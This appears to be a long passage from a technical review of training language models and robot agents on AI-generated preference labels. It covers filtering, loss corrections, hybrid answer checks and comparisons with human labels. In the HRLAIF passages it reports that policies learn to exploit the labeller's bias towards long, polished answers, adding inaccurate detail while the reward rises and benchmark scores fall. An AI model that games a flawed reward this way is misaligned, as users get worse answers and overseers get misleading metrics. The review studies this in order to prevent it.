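| Press a button | 0.594 | 81% |
| Open a window | 0.547 | 94% |
| Open a drawer | 0.477 | 93% |
| Open a door | 0.485 | 89% |
| Open a microwave | 0.753 | 40% |
| Turn on a burner | 0.702 | 41% |
| Flip a light switch | 0.604 | 56% |

The first four rows are from Meta-World, where Ovis2 showed the position bias described earlier. Its default choice, the second image, is right about half of the time, so the useful information comes from the cases where it chose the first. Judging from the figures, Ovis2 was right in about nine out of ten of those cases for the window, but only about a third of them for the drawer. Random image order cancels out the default choices, so the reward model can still use the window labels. The remaining signal is weak, though, because labels that favour the better image 55% of the time produce a score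 gap of only 0.2.

The table doesn't show that Qwen3-VL is the better labeller, because its prompt included the rule used in the answer key, which is to judge by the object first and then by the gripper. The only question in the Meta-World prompt was in which image the goal was better achieved. If the drawer is closed in both images, "no difference" is a reasonable answer to that question, but under the answer key the image with the gripper nearer the handle is better.

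### Hints compared with direct rewards

The team compared VLM-PBRS with the sparse task reward alone, with hand-written dense rewards that used exact positions, and with *RL-VLM-F*, which uses score-as-reward. They added the task reward to the *RL-VLM-F* scores to make that comparison fairer. They ran training five times in each setting and measured the discounted task reward, which also depends on how quickly the agent finishes.

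With the sparse task reward alone, a few runs reached the goal by chance and then learned quickly, while many never reached it and stayed at zero. VLM-PBRS learned faster on every task. On the button and window tasks, all of its runs came close to the best policy within 200,000 steps, and on the button task it beat the hand-written reward. Progress in the kitchen was slower and less reliable. On the drawer and door tasks, where the labels were no better than always choosing one side, VLM-PBRS did only slightly better than the task reward alone and far worse than the hand-written reward.

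Adding the scores directly worked about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks. Label accuracy does not explain this pattern, since the burner labels were right 70% of the time and the window labels only 55%.

The comparison disadvantages *RL-VLM-F*, whose original experiments used larger labellers. The baseline here used the same small models and single prompt as VLM-PBRS, and omitted the original's second step, which derives the label from a written description. The results therefore support using poor labels as hints instead of as rewards, but they provide little evidence about which method is better when the labels are good.

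### Deliberately wrong labels

Müller and Kudenko separated the effect of accuracy from the quirks of a particular model by replacing the labeller on the door task with correct labels and reversing a fixed share of them at random. They trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy. Agents learned faster as accuracy rose, with clear gains from 0.6 upwards. Even when every label was wrong, so that the potential pointed away from the goal, the agents still learned to open the door.

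The paper reports that runs below 0.5 tended to do worse than the sparse reward early in training. It also reports that all VLM-PBRS runs did better than the sparse reward, perhaps because even misleading hints made the agents explore more. Both can be true if the wrong labels hurt at first and helped later.

The theorem predicts that an agent that keeps exploring will recover from all-wrong labels, but recovery also depends on the task. Some agents could open this door by chance. In the game NetHack, where agents with only the task reward never reached the deeper levels, a potential that pointed the wrong way could keep an agent from the goal throughout any practical amount of training. The tests at intermediate levels of accuracy were also mild, because the errors were random.

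Five labels per batch gave the worst results on all four Meta-World tasks, while 10, 20 and 40 gave similar results. A loss function designed for noisy labels made no clear difference, possibly because Ovis2's errors came from a consistent bias towards the second image.

### Potentials from code and milestones

A language model can also write the potential as a program. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, GPT-4o reads a description of the task and the state variables. It writes Python code that splits the task into subtasks, detects which one the agent is on and measures the progress so far. One exchange with the model is enough, and training needs no preference labels. The agent also receives a short description of its current subtask, such as "Grasp object".

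This method succeeded nearly every time on two difficult robot tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, while the success rates of the methods it was compared with stayed below 15%. Agents learned more slowly without the subtask descriptions, but still did better than with a complete reward function written by a language model. The code needs state variables with known meanings, such as the position of the peg, whereas VLM-PBRS gets its labels from images. Müller and Kudenko mention a similar obstacle for a 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, which builds potentials from a language model's background knowledge but needs a hand-made translation of states and actions into text.

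*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary pre-trained models can recognise progress in tasks that take a language agent many steps. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a set of household chores, and ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments. Seven models from the MiMo and Qwen families correctly picked which of two situations was further along in 80–98% of cases, far more often than the small vision-language models did for the robot arm.

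Comparisons alone give no fixed scale, so Zhao and colleagues used each task's description and one successful attempt to draw up a list of milestones, each with a value between 0 and 1. For a task such as putting a clean mug on a shelf, the list might include finding the mug and washing it. The potential of a situation was the value of the most advanced milestone it had reached. Placing a situation on this list was harder than comparing two situations. Placement accuracy was 48–88%, compared with 15–20% for guessing.

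They then trained three small language models as agents, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model supplying the potentials. The baseline was GRPO, which samples several attempts at a task and rewards each one relative to the group, here using only success or failure. The potentials raised success rates in all six combinations of model and environment, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points, averaged over three runs each.

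These gains come without the guarantee that the best policies are preserved, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The reward for each step has the potential-based form, but when they add up the rewards that follow an action, they discount them by γρ instead of γ, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The potentials in between cancel only at ρ = 1, so at lower values the labeller's assessment of the route affects which actions the agent learns to prefer. The heavier discount also shrinks the task reward. If γρ were 0.5, success ten steps later would count for only about 0.001 of its full value, and an agent that had to undo a milestone to finish the task would have little reason to do so. Zhao and colleagues chose this discount to credit useful steps in failed attempts.

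### Where the task reward comes from

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of the task reward, even when that reward is badly specified. If a simulator counts a drawer as open once it has moved a centimetre, the best policy is still to move it a centimetre, even if the labeller prefers a fully open drawer. Under *RL-VLM-F*, a good labeller could correct that mistake.

Many tasks, such as summarising a post or cleaning a table, have no such check. If a language model judges success there, its errors are back in the objective and the theorem no longer protects against them. Where a reliable check does exist, the evidence favours keeping it as the objective, especially with a weak labeller. The labels then only have to be good enough to lead the agent to its first success.

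## Filtering and correcting labels, and adding human ones

When no simulator can check success, training still optimises for the labels, so the designer has to improve them or make training less sensitive to their errors. Both approaches require information that the original label lacks, such as the labeller's answer when the two responses are shown in the opposite order, an estimate of its error rate, a correct solution or a person's opinion. Each remedy can correct only the errors that this extra information reveals.

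### Discarding pairs whose winner changes

The easiest way to get more information about a label is to query the model again with the two items swapped. If the winner changes, the program drops the pair. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*. Their program described each clip by listing the positions of the gripper, object and target over ten steps, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chose the better of two clips. They measured accuracy against the simulator's hand-written reward.

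| Task | Pairs discarded | Accuracy without the swap check | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 36.7% | 63.1% | 72.3% |
| Open a door | 37.9% | 60.1% | 65.2% |
| Unlock a door | 34.1% | 66.3% | 71.7% |
| Pull a handle | 37.4% | 61.1% | 67.7% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from removing pairs whose two answers contradict each other. One answer is right and the other wrong, so accuracy on these pairs is 50%. On the button task, they made up 36.7% of pairs, and accuracy on the rest was 72.3%. Together these give an overall accuracy of 64.1%, close to the 63.1% measured without the check. The same calculation comes within about two points on the other tasks. The check doesn't correct any labels, and 28% of those it kept on the button task were wrong in both orders.

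Discarding pairs whose two answers disagree also exaggerates close preferences. Suppose each answer independently favours clip A with probability 0.6. Both answers favour A 36% of the time and B 16% of the time, so 69% of the remaining labels favour A, and the fitted score gap doubles from 0.41 to 0.81.

The alternative is to keep the contradictory pairs as ties, which on average gives the same labels as asking once in a random order. Tu and colleagues compared the two methods and concluded that discarding the pairs made reward learning more efficient. Early in training, both clips usually show failures, and GPT-4o-mini often reported a difference between them that did not exist.

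Better labels alone did not solve the button task, so the team also had GPT-4o-mini write clips. The model received the better clip of a pair and wrote ten new states that began at the same point and came closer to the goal. The program checked the new clip's length and format, then stored it as preferred to the real one. The written clip did not have to obey the laws of physics, because it was used only to train the reward model.

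With 2,000 queries per task, the full method performed about as well across eight tasks as PEBBLE, an earlier preference-based method that took its labels from the hand-written reward. Removing the written clips hurt performance the most. Training on written clips alone made fast progress early on but often became unstable later. The clips reflect the labeller's interpretation of the goal, so they help if that interpretation is right but can't reveal an error in it. For example, the straight-line labeller would write a clip of a walk to the wall and label it the better attempt.

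### Changing the loss

A designer can keep suspect labels but reduce their influence on the reward model. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, that influence is greatest when the labels contradict the model's predictions.

Label smoothing moves each label part of the way towards an even split. Luu and colleagues, who used ratings instead of pairs, tried it with three rating classes, lowering the target for the chosen class from 1 to 0.93 and raising each of the others from 0 to 0.03. It did not help on the drawer-opening task. They suspect that the method is poorly suited to a vision-language model because it assumes that errors are uniform and occur at a fixed rate, and the true rate is hard to estimate.

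An absolute-error loss worked better. It sums the absolute differences between the label and the predicted probabilities, which equals 2(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of the labelled class. When P is 0.01, cross-entropy is 4.6 and the absolute error is 1.98. As P approaches 0, cross-entropy grows without limit, while the absolute error never exceeds 2. This change brought the largest improvement on the Meta-World tasks of any that Luu and colleagues made to the original rating method.

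Applying the same loss to pairs shows what it gives up. If a share q of the labels favours item a, the average loss is

2[q − (2q − 1)σ(d)]

where d is the score gap. For any q above one half, this keeps falling as d grows. Random flips therefore don't change which item wins, but a 60% majority and a 99% majority both push the gap as wide as it will go. The loss also makes the reward model stubborn. At a gap of 3, a contradicting label pulls about a tenth as hard as it would under cross-entropy. That protects a reward model that is right. If it has already learned to favour long answers, the labels it ignores are the correct ones.

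Robust DPO tries to undo the flips instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) proposed it in *Provably Robust DPO*. Let L(d) = −log σ(d) be the ordinary DPO loss for a pair, where d is now the preferred response's DPO score minus the rejected one's. L(−d) is the loss if the label were reversed. With a flip rate of e, the robust loss is

[(1 − e) L(d) − e L(−d)] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.2, the robust loss is 1.33 L(d) − 0.33 L(−d). Suppose the correct response leads by 1.1, so the ordinary loss is 0.29 for a correct label and 1.39 for a reversed one. The robust loss is then −0.08 for the correct label and 1.75 for the reversed one. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average robust loss is 0.8 × (−0.08) + 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.29, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label.

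Label smoothing adds a share of the loss for the reversed label and robust DPO subtracts one, so they move the scores in opposite directions. If an error-free labeller would prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, randomly flipping 20% of the labels reduces that to 74%. Plain training then gives a gap of 1.05 between the two responses' scores, instead of 2.20. Smoothing at the same rate of 20% reduces the gap further, to 0.59, and the robust loss restores it to 2.20.

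The correction becomes less reliable as e rises. At 0.45 the loss is 5.5 L(d) − 4.5 L(−d), which magnifies random variation in the sample. At 0.5 the formula divides by zero, and no other formula would do better, because labels that are right half the time contain no information about the order.

The correction also needs an accurate flip rate. If the true rate is 0.1 and the designer assumes 0.2, labels favour a in the example 82% of the time, and the formula gives a true preference of (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6, or 103%. No finite gap can produce a preference above 100%, so training keeps widening the gap. A single average rate also does not correct a consistent bias. If the labeller always gets a certain type of pair wrong, its labels for those pairs look unanimous, and the correction strengthens them.

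### Checking answers by task type

Error rates near one half do occur. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5-turbo to label nine responses to each of 18,500 Chinese and English prompts. They asked the model for its reasons first and averaged its scores with each pair shown in both orders. People then checked a sample of 500 pairs in each category. The "hybrid" column gives the accuracy of the team's remedy.

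| Category | Plain labels | Hybrid labels |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Maths | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| Reasoning, reading and summaries | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| All | 58.6% | 68.4% |

On multiple-choice questions, the plain labels were no more accurate than chance. The labeller tended to give higher scores to detailed, well-presented answers, whether or not they were correct.

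The team trained a 13-billion-parameter model, based on Llama 2, on the plain labels. Annotators compared the trained and starting models' answers to 240 prompts without knowing which model wrote which. They also marked whether each answer was satisfactory, which required it to be honest, harmless and useful. The trained model had a win ratio of 58.1%, but only 58.3% of its answers were satisfactory, compared with 62.9% of the starting model's. With longer training, this share fell to 54.6%. The average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and coding dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps.

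Both results can hold because the wins came mostly from better presentation of answers that were already satisfactory, while the added detail introduced mistakes elsewhere. One prompt gave a line from a classical Chinese poem and asked for the next. The starting model gave only the next line, while the trained model quoted much more of the poem and added inaccurate commentary on it. Plain RLAIF would have looked successful in an evaluation that only counted wins.

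For maths and multiple-choice questions, hybrid labelling replaces the single judgement with a procedure that uses a standard answer:

1. The labeller extracts the final answer from each response and checks it against the standard answer.
2. A response with a correct answer beats one with a wrong answer.
3. If both are correct, the labeller compares the reasoning, step by step.
4. If both are wrong, the pair gets no label and adds nothing to the loss.

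The team used a different procedure for harmful prompts. They gave the starting model 14,000 of these prompts and removed responses containing refusal phrases. GPT-4 then identified the harmful responses among the rest with about 88% accuracy. The starting model rewrote these to be harmless, and each rewrite became the preferred response in a pair with its original. This produced about 1,000 pairs, all from prompts that the model had answered harmfully.

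The model trained on the hybrid labels gave 156 satisfactory answers out of 240 (65.0%), and its win ratio against the starting model was 56.9%. It gave only five more satisfactory answers than the starting model, which could be luck, but its lead of 16 over plain RLAIF is more convincing. Its benchmark average after 360 steps was 47.3, the same as before training. On a test with prompts about minority groups, toxic responses fell from 1.84% to 0.61%, compared with 0.76% for plain RLAIF.

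Better labels seem to have preserved the model's abilities more than they improved them. The number of satisfactory answers to multiple-choice questions rose from 12 to 15 out of 20, but in maths all three models scored 5 out of 20, despite the large gain in label accuracy. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, plain RLAIF brought some improvement, while the hybrid version did not.

The usual check on a reward model, its accuracy on held-out labels from its own labeller, would not have revealed the problem. Those labels contain the same errors, and the plain reward model reached 85.0% accuracy on them, compared with 85.7% for the hybrid one.

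The extra steps raised the labelling cost only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35 per prompt, but they need standard answers. For code, Li and colleagues suggest using unit tests instead. Open questions and summaries kept their old labels, and the procedure doesn't check for invented details in otherwise correct answers. With long enough training, both versions got worse on the benchmarks while the reward kept rising.

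### Sending selected pairs to people

Where no standard answer exists, a person can supply the missing judgement, and the question is which pairs to send. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, let the reward model choose. Their labeller was LIV, a model that measures how well an image matches a written description. It scored every image in two robot clips against the task description, and the clip with the higher total won. The program compared each label with the reward model's current prediction and sorted the labels by how badly they disagreed:

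- If the disagreement was small, it kept the label.
- If the disagreement was very large, it reversed the label.
- In between, it treated the pair as uncertain and sent a random selection to people, within a fixed budget.

The human labels trained both the reward model and two small layers added to LIV. These layers also learned to predict the robot's action from two consecutive images. Without this prediction task, success rose at first and then declined as the policy moved on to situations the human labels had not covered.

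On five Meta-World tasks, this method with 1,000 human labels matched PEBBLE with 2,000. A version without the sorting, which chose pairs for human labelling at random, beat PEBBLE with the same number of human labels but did worse than the full method. After adapting LIV on one task, such as closing a window, the team needed only 500 human labels on a related task, such as opening it, to match PEBBLE with 2,000.

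Ghosh and colleagues found that without any human labels, the sorting failed and made the errors worse. The method relies on neural networks learning general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so early disagreement should indicate a wrong label. But a consistent bias is also a general pattern, so the network learns it early too. Suppose the reward model has learned the straight-line rule and gives the wrong state a lead of 2.4. A label that repeats the mistake then has a loss of 0.09 and looks clean, while a correct label has a loss of 2.5 and may be reversed. A person never sees the pairs on which the labeller and the reward model make the same mistake.

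The swap check has the same weakness if designers use it to choose which pairs people see. They can guard against this by reserving some of the human labelling budget for pairs drawn at random, including pairs that no automatic signal flags.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A designer can also use human labels on a random sample of pairs to measure the AI labeller's bias and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Suppose the AI prefers the longer response in 60% of 100,000 pairs, and people label 1,000 of those pairs, chosen at random. On that sample, the AI prefers the longer response 61% of the time and people prefer it 49% of the time. The corrected estimate of how often people would prefer the longer response across all 100,000 pairs is 60% + (49% − 61%) = 48%.

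The same correction works on a training loss:

corrected loss = AI loss on all pairs + (human loss − AI loss) on the pairs that people labelled

On average, this equals the loss that human labels for every pair would have given, however biased the AI is. It can therefore correct the length bias that swap checks and robust losses leave in place, as long as the human labellers do not share that bias.

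The AI labels add less precision than their number suggests. For example, a labeller might agree with people on 78% of pairs, with each of the two possible answers right half of the time. For estimating a share like the one above, the plain correction then reduces the variance per human label from 0.25 to 0.22, so 1,000 human labels give as much precision as about 1,140 would alone. Giving the AI labels a weight of 0.56, the optimal value here, raises that to about 1,460, and adding more AI labels cannot raise it further. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove a related limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, which is that AI labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

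The human-labelled pairs have to be a random sample, or the designer has to weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. If people label only doubtful pairs, the correction holds only for those pairs. The subtraction can also make the loss fall without limit on pairs where people and the AI disagree, as in robust DPO, so the designer has to keep a large reward model from memorising them.

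### Ratings that vary by chance

A labeller that gives numerical ratings may score the same answer 7 on one occasion and 6 on another, and the training algorithm can magnify the difference. GRPO, for example, subtracts the average rating of the answers to a prompt from each rating and usually divides the result by the ratings' standard deviation, which enlarges differences when the standard deviation is below 1.

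Suppose eight answers are equally good, but seven get a 7 and one gets a 6 by chance. The average is 6.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the answer with the 6 has a normalised score of −0.875/0.33, or −2.65. Now suppose the eighth answer is terrible and gets a 1. The average is 6.25 and the standard deviation is 1.98, so its normalised score is again −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore penalises a one-point error as much as a real six-point difference.

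The designer can have the labeller rate some answers repeatedly to measure how much the ratings of one answer vary by chance, then use that standard deviation as the smallest allowed divisor. If it is 1, the unlucky answer now receives −0.875, and the terrible one still receives −2.65. Averaging four independent ratings halves the standard deviation but takes four times as many queries. The probability-weighted score from direct scoring removes some of the variation with a single query.

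A labeller that scores every answer too high by the same amount does no harm here, because subtracting the group's average score removes the excess. A preference for long answers remains after all of these steps, because it raises the scores of only the long answers in the group.

### Reading the preference from the judge's activations

A designer can also leave the judge unchanged and take labels from the classifier that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on judges' internal activations, instead of from the judge's final verdicts. The version that needs the least compute averages the judge's provisional verdict at each layer over both orders of the responses, then fits a logistic regression with 41 parameters to human labels.

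With 256 human labels, this classifier reached an average accuracy of 68.2% over six judges and four benchmarks. Averaging the judge's written verdicts over both orders of the responses gave 60.0%, and telling the judge to ignore length and position gave 61.7%. The classifier's advantage depends heavily on the data. The table gives results for the stronger version of the classifier, which reads the full activations. The second column shows how often a rule based on length alone predicts the human label.

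| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, both orders | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-safe | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Labels read from the judge's activations are far more accurate than its verdicts where length predicts the human label well. They are less accurate than the verdicts on HH-RLHF, a set of ordinary assistant dialogues, and give no advantage on two benchmarks where the judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram recommend the method only where a rule based on length reaches about 75% accuracy.

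They also used DPO to train small policies on each set of labels and tested how often each policy ranked new pairs correctly. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 46.3% after training on the judge's verdicts, 78.7% with labels from the 41-parameter classifier and 82.5% with human labels. The test had only 80 pairs, and the shorter answer is usually the right one on this benchmark, so the policy may have learned little more than to prefer shorter answers. On RewardBench 2, the corresponding scores were 90.6%, 93.1% and 96.0%.

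Locating a bias in the network is not enough to correct the labels. The pair found a direction in the activations that encodes length, and removing it eliminated the length bias but left agreement with people unchanged. The improvement came from fitting a classifier to human labels, and it does not transfer well between judges. A classifier fitted on other judges raised an unseen judge's accuracy by 8 points on LLMBar but lowered it slightly on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. A policy's responses also change as it trains, so the classifier would probably need new human labels along the way. It also needs access to activations, which rules out most commercial models.

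### Evidence against weighting by reliability

Several of these remedies assume that a reward model learns more from comparisons that look reliable. Li tested this assumption in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* on six datasets of subjective preferences. The paper used more than ten signs of reliability, including agreement between judges, the annotator's proficiency in English and the number of reviews an item had received.

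Weighting comparisons by the best of these signals changed the average prediction loss by at most 0.0002 on four datasets, where statistical tests ruled out an effect as large as 0.005. It made predictions worse on the other two, UltraFeedback and the original Chatbot Arena data.

The conflict with the results of Tu and colleagues may come from the amount and quality of the data. The Arena data has 40,000 comparisons of 63 models, so chance errors have largely averaged out before any weighting. The robot tasks had 2,000 queries, and little more than 60% of the labels were correct. Li also measured only predictions and trained no policies. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a filter helps because it raises label accuracy. Removing close pairs will always raise accuracy, even if those pairs were useful.

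On JudgeBench, the majority vote of 38 judges was right 70.4% of the time. Weighting each judge's vote by its record on pairs with known answers raised this to 73.9%.

Li's finding that full panels beat selected ones is less secure. It depends on a final calibration step, which in one test on JudgeBench raised accuracy from 74.1% to 99.9%. That step only adjusts a single combined probability and uses no new information about which answer is right. Most likely, the data always coded the right answer as 1, so the calibration learned to predict 1 every time. In that case, the very low losses are weak evidence about the judges. The tests of reliability signals used other datasets.

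### Matching the remedy to the error

An audit that splits errors by type indicates which row of this table applies.

| Error | Remedies that reach it | Remedies that leave it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Chance errors that differ between queries | Swap check, absolute-error loss, robust DPO with the right flip rate, repeated queries | Answer checks, on tasks without a standard answer |
| Position bias | Both orders, then averaging or discarding | Repeating the query in the same order |
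| Preference for length or style | Human labels on random pairs, statistical correction, a classifier on activations where length misleads the judge | Swap check, robust losses, sending only doubtful pairs to people |
| Wrong final answers | Standard answers, unit tests | Robust losses when labels are near chance |
| Invented details in open-ended answers | Human labels, checks against a source text | Swap check, final-answer checks |
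| Misunderstood goal | A corrected prompt, human labels on random pairs | Clips written by the labeller, reversing labels that the reward model disputes |
| Invented differences between equal items | Discarding, ties | Forcing a choice |
| Chance variation in ratings | Averaging, a minimum divisor | Dividing by the group's own spread |

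## AI labels compared with human labels: quality, robustness and cost

Many of the remedies above use human labels to catch errors that automatic checks miss. That works only if people make fewer errors than the AI labeller, or at least different ones, and if their labels are affordable.

### The same pairs, labelled twice

Lee and colleagues compared human and AI labels on the same pairs of responses. People had already labelled about 92,000 pairs for summaries and more than 40,000 each for helpful and harmless dialogue, and the large PaLM 2 then labelled them too. For each task, the team trained one reward model on the human labels and one on the AI labels, and used each reward model to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2.

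Three human raters judged the results for each of about 2,000 prompts. For summaries and helpful dialogue, they ranked the responses without ties. The table shows how often the first policy in each row won.

| Comparison | Summaries | Corrected for length | Helpful dialogue | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
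| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the differences between AI and human labels was statistically significant. A gap of a few points could still exist, since a comparison on 500 prompts, for example, has a margin of error of about 4 points.

To correct for length, Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then read off the win rate at equal length. On summaries, the win rate fell from 71% to 59% with AI labels and from 73% to 61% with human labels, so the lead over an even split more than halved in both cases. The correction may have removed some real difference in quality, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and Lee and colleagues call the method imperfect. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label brought a meaningful improvement after the correction.

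For harmless dialogue, raters judged 64% of the starting model's responses harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels. This is the one task where AI labels clearly did better. But the raters did not judge whether the responses were useful, so a policy that refused every request would score 100%.

The policy trained on human labels and the one trained on AI labels both produced summaries with false statements. One summary from the human-label policy gave the writer's age as 20, though the post does not mention an age. One from the AI-label policy gave the price of a used computer as 7,000 kr, but that price included the monitor. The team noticed that the human-label policy's summaries sometimes contained made-up facts where the AI-label policy's did not, but a blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage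 or coherence. The trial did not include maths or multiple-choice questions, on which AI labels were close to chance in the *HRLAIF* experiment.

Direct scoring did well even with a small labeller. When the smallest PaLM 2 rated the summaries during training, the resulting policy beat the starting model 74% of the time. A policy trained with the same labeller and a separate reward model beat it 68% of the time, and raters preferred the directly scored policy in 60% of head-to-head comparisons between the two (56% after the length correction). The policy trained on human labels beat the starting model 73% of the time, but raters did not compare it with the directly scored policy.

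Adding AI labels to human ones brought no gain. A policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. The team suggests training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's responses, or using far more AI labels than human ones, but it tested neither.

### Why not copy the labeller?

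A model that can judge answers can usually write them too. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, asked whether training on such a model's judgements is more useful than training on its answers. They pointed out that popular training recipes first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. The apparent benefit of the labels might simply come from switching to a stronger model.

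The experiment used several open base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, and one fixed set of prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the RLAIF version, the base model was first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each of the other prompts, GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the model in training, and the model learned from these labels through DPO. In the other version, the base model was trained to imitate GPT-4's answers to all of the prompts, with no preference labels.

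The test was AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older GPT-3 model on 805 instructions. AI feedback often produced a win rate more than ten percentage points higher than imitating GPT-3.5 did. But imitating GPT-4 worked as well as AI feedback, or better, with every base model. When GPT-4 wrote both the answers for the first stage of RLAIF and the preference labels, the labels added little or nothing. Repeating the experiment with Claude as teacher and labeller gave similar results.

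The team illustrates one possible reason with a toy problem that has 100 answers. The teacher's answers are typically better than about 80% of them, and the student's better than about 40%. The student learns from 500,000 correctly labelled pairs of its own answers. It improves, but still does worse than a student that copies the teacher, because its samples contain hardly any of the best answers. The KL penalty also limits how far training can make those rare answers more common.

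The base model also had a large effect on the win rate. Mistral 7B reached 71.1% when it learned from comparisons that included its own answers, and 68.5% when they included Llama 7B's instead. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral 7B's.

The evaluation used no human judges and could have been biased towards either group of models. GPT-4 labelled the training preferences and also judged the test with the same prompt, which should have helped the models trained on its preferences. But GPT-4 had also written the answers that the imitating models learned to copy, and it may have favoured answers in a style like its own.

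The objection concerns the value of AI labels when a stronger model is available to copy. It does not show that human labels are better, and it can't explain all of Lee and colleagues' results. When they tested direct scoring on helpful dialogue, they used the same model as the labeller and the starting policy, so the policy had no stronger model to imitate. The trained policy still beat the starting model 66% of the time.

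Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, so their comparisons can teach a model to write better answers than they could have written. For a language model, comparing may be harder than writing, because it requires reading two whole answers as well as the prompt.

Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, repeats the objection in a review of the field. Practice has since moved towards a method that combines imitation with feedback. Lambert calls it on-policy distillation and names Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with new forms of distillation. The student writes an answer, and each token it chooses earns a reward of

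log(teacher's probability of the token / student's probability of the token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.1, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the reward is about −1.6. The student gets feedback on every token it writes. A student that only copies finished answers never learns to recover from its own mistakes, which can build up over a long answer. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, and often a teacher that splits text into the same tokens as the student, so most commercial models can't be used as the teacher.

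### Small labellers trained on human labels

A labeller can be much weaker than the policy it helps to train. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on part of a set of 100,000 human-labelled dialogue pairs. They then used it to label the remaining pairs and trained larger models on those labels with DPO. For comparison, they trained other models on the original human labels for the same pairs.

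A separate reward model gave about equal scores to answers from policies trained on AI labels and those trained on human labels, and often scored the AI-label group higher. This held for policies with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the two groups' answers on 100 prompts per policy and chose each group's about half of the time. Yet the small labeller had agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs.

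Most of the small labeller's disagreements with people were on pairs of responses close in quality. Where they disagreed, the separate reward model scored the labeller's choice only 0.36 points lower than the other response on average, and scored it higher on 44% of these pairs. Where they agreed, the chosen response scored 2.27 points higher on average. Over all pairs, the chosen response scored higher by an average of 1.23 points with AI labels and 1.52 with human labels. The small labeller therefore preserved about four fifths of the quality difference, although only three fifths of its labels matched the human ones.

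In Tao and Li's experiments, a policy trained only on the pairs where the labeller disagreed with people still gained 1.79 points, compared with 2.61 for the full set. Much of that gain may have come from learning to answer like an assistant at all, because the comparison was with a base model without any fine-tuning and the training included a stage of imitating the chosen responses.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, extended the method by giving confident labels more weight. If the small labeller's scores for two responses differ by d, the pair's weight in the loss is

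2 × (σ(d) − 0.5)

which is 0 for a tie, 0.46 at d = 1 and 0.91 at d = 3. With human labels for only 20% of the data, this beat ordinary DPO on all of the human labels. But each result comes from a single run, and another reward model did the scoring. The score measures improvement over a fine-tuned model, and the fine-tuning used the responses that each labeller had chosen, so the two groups did not start from the same point.

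Both studies show that a small labeller can reduce the number of human labels needed, but both still used some. Tao and Li's labeller still worked well with human labels for one sixteenth of the data, or about 6,250 pairs. Afzali and colleagues used human labels for 20% of their data, or about 34,000 pairs. Training on human labels may also explain why OPT-125M was a better labeller than GPT-4 in Tao and Li's test. GPT-4 had only a prompt, while OPT-125M had learned from thousands of examples what these particular people preferred. It would have learned their biases too, and a reward model with similar biases would not penalise them.

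### How noisy and how biased people are

Patel repeats Lambert's rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are biased but have little noise. The rule is only partly right, and neither Lambert nor Patel supports it with measurements.

Human judgements are noisy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, 20% of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

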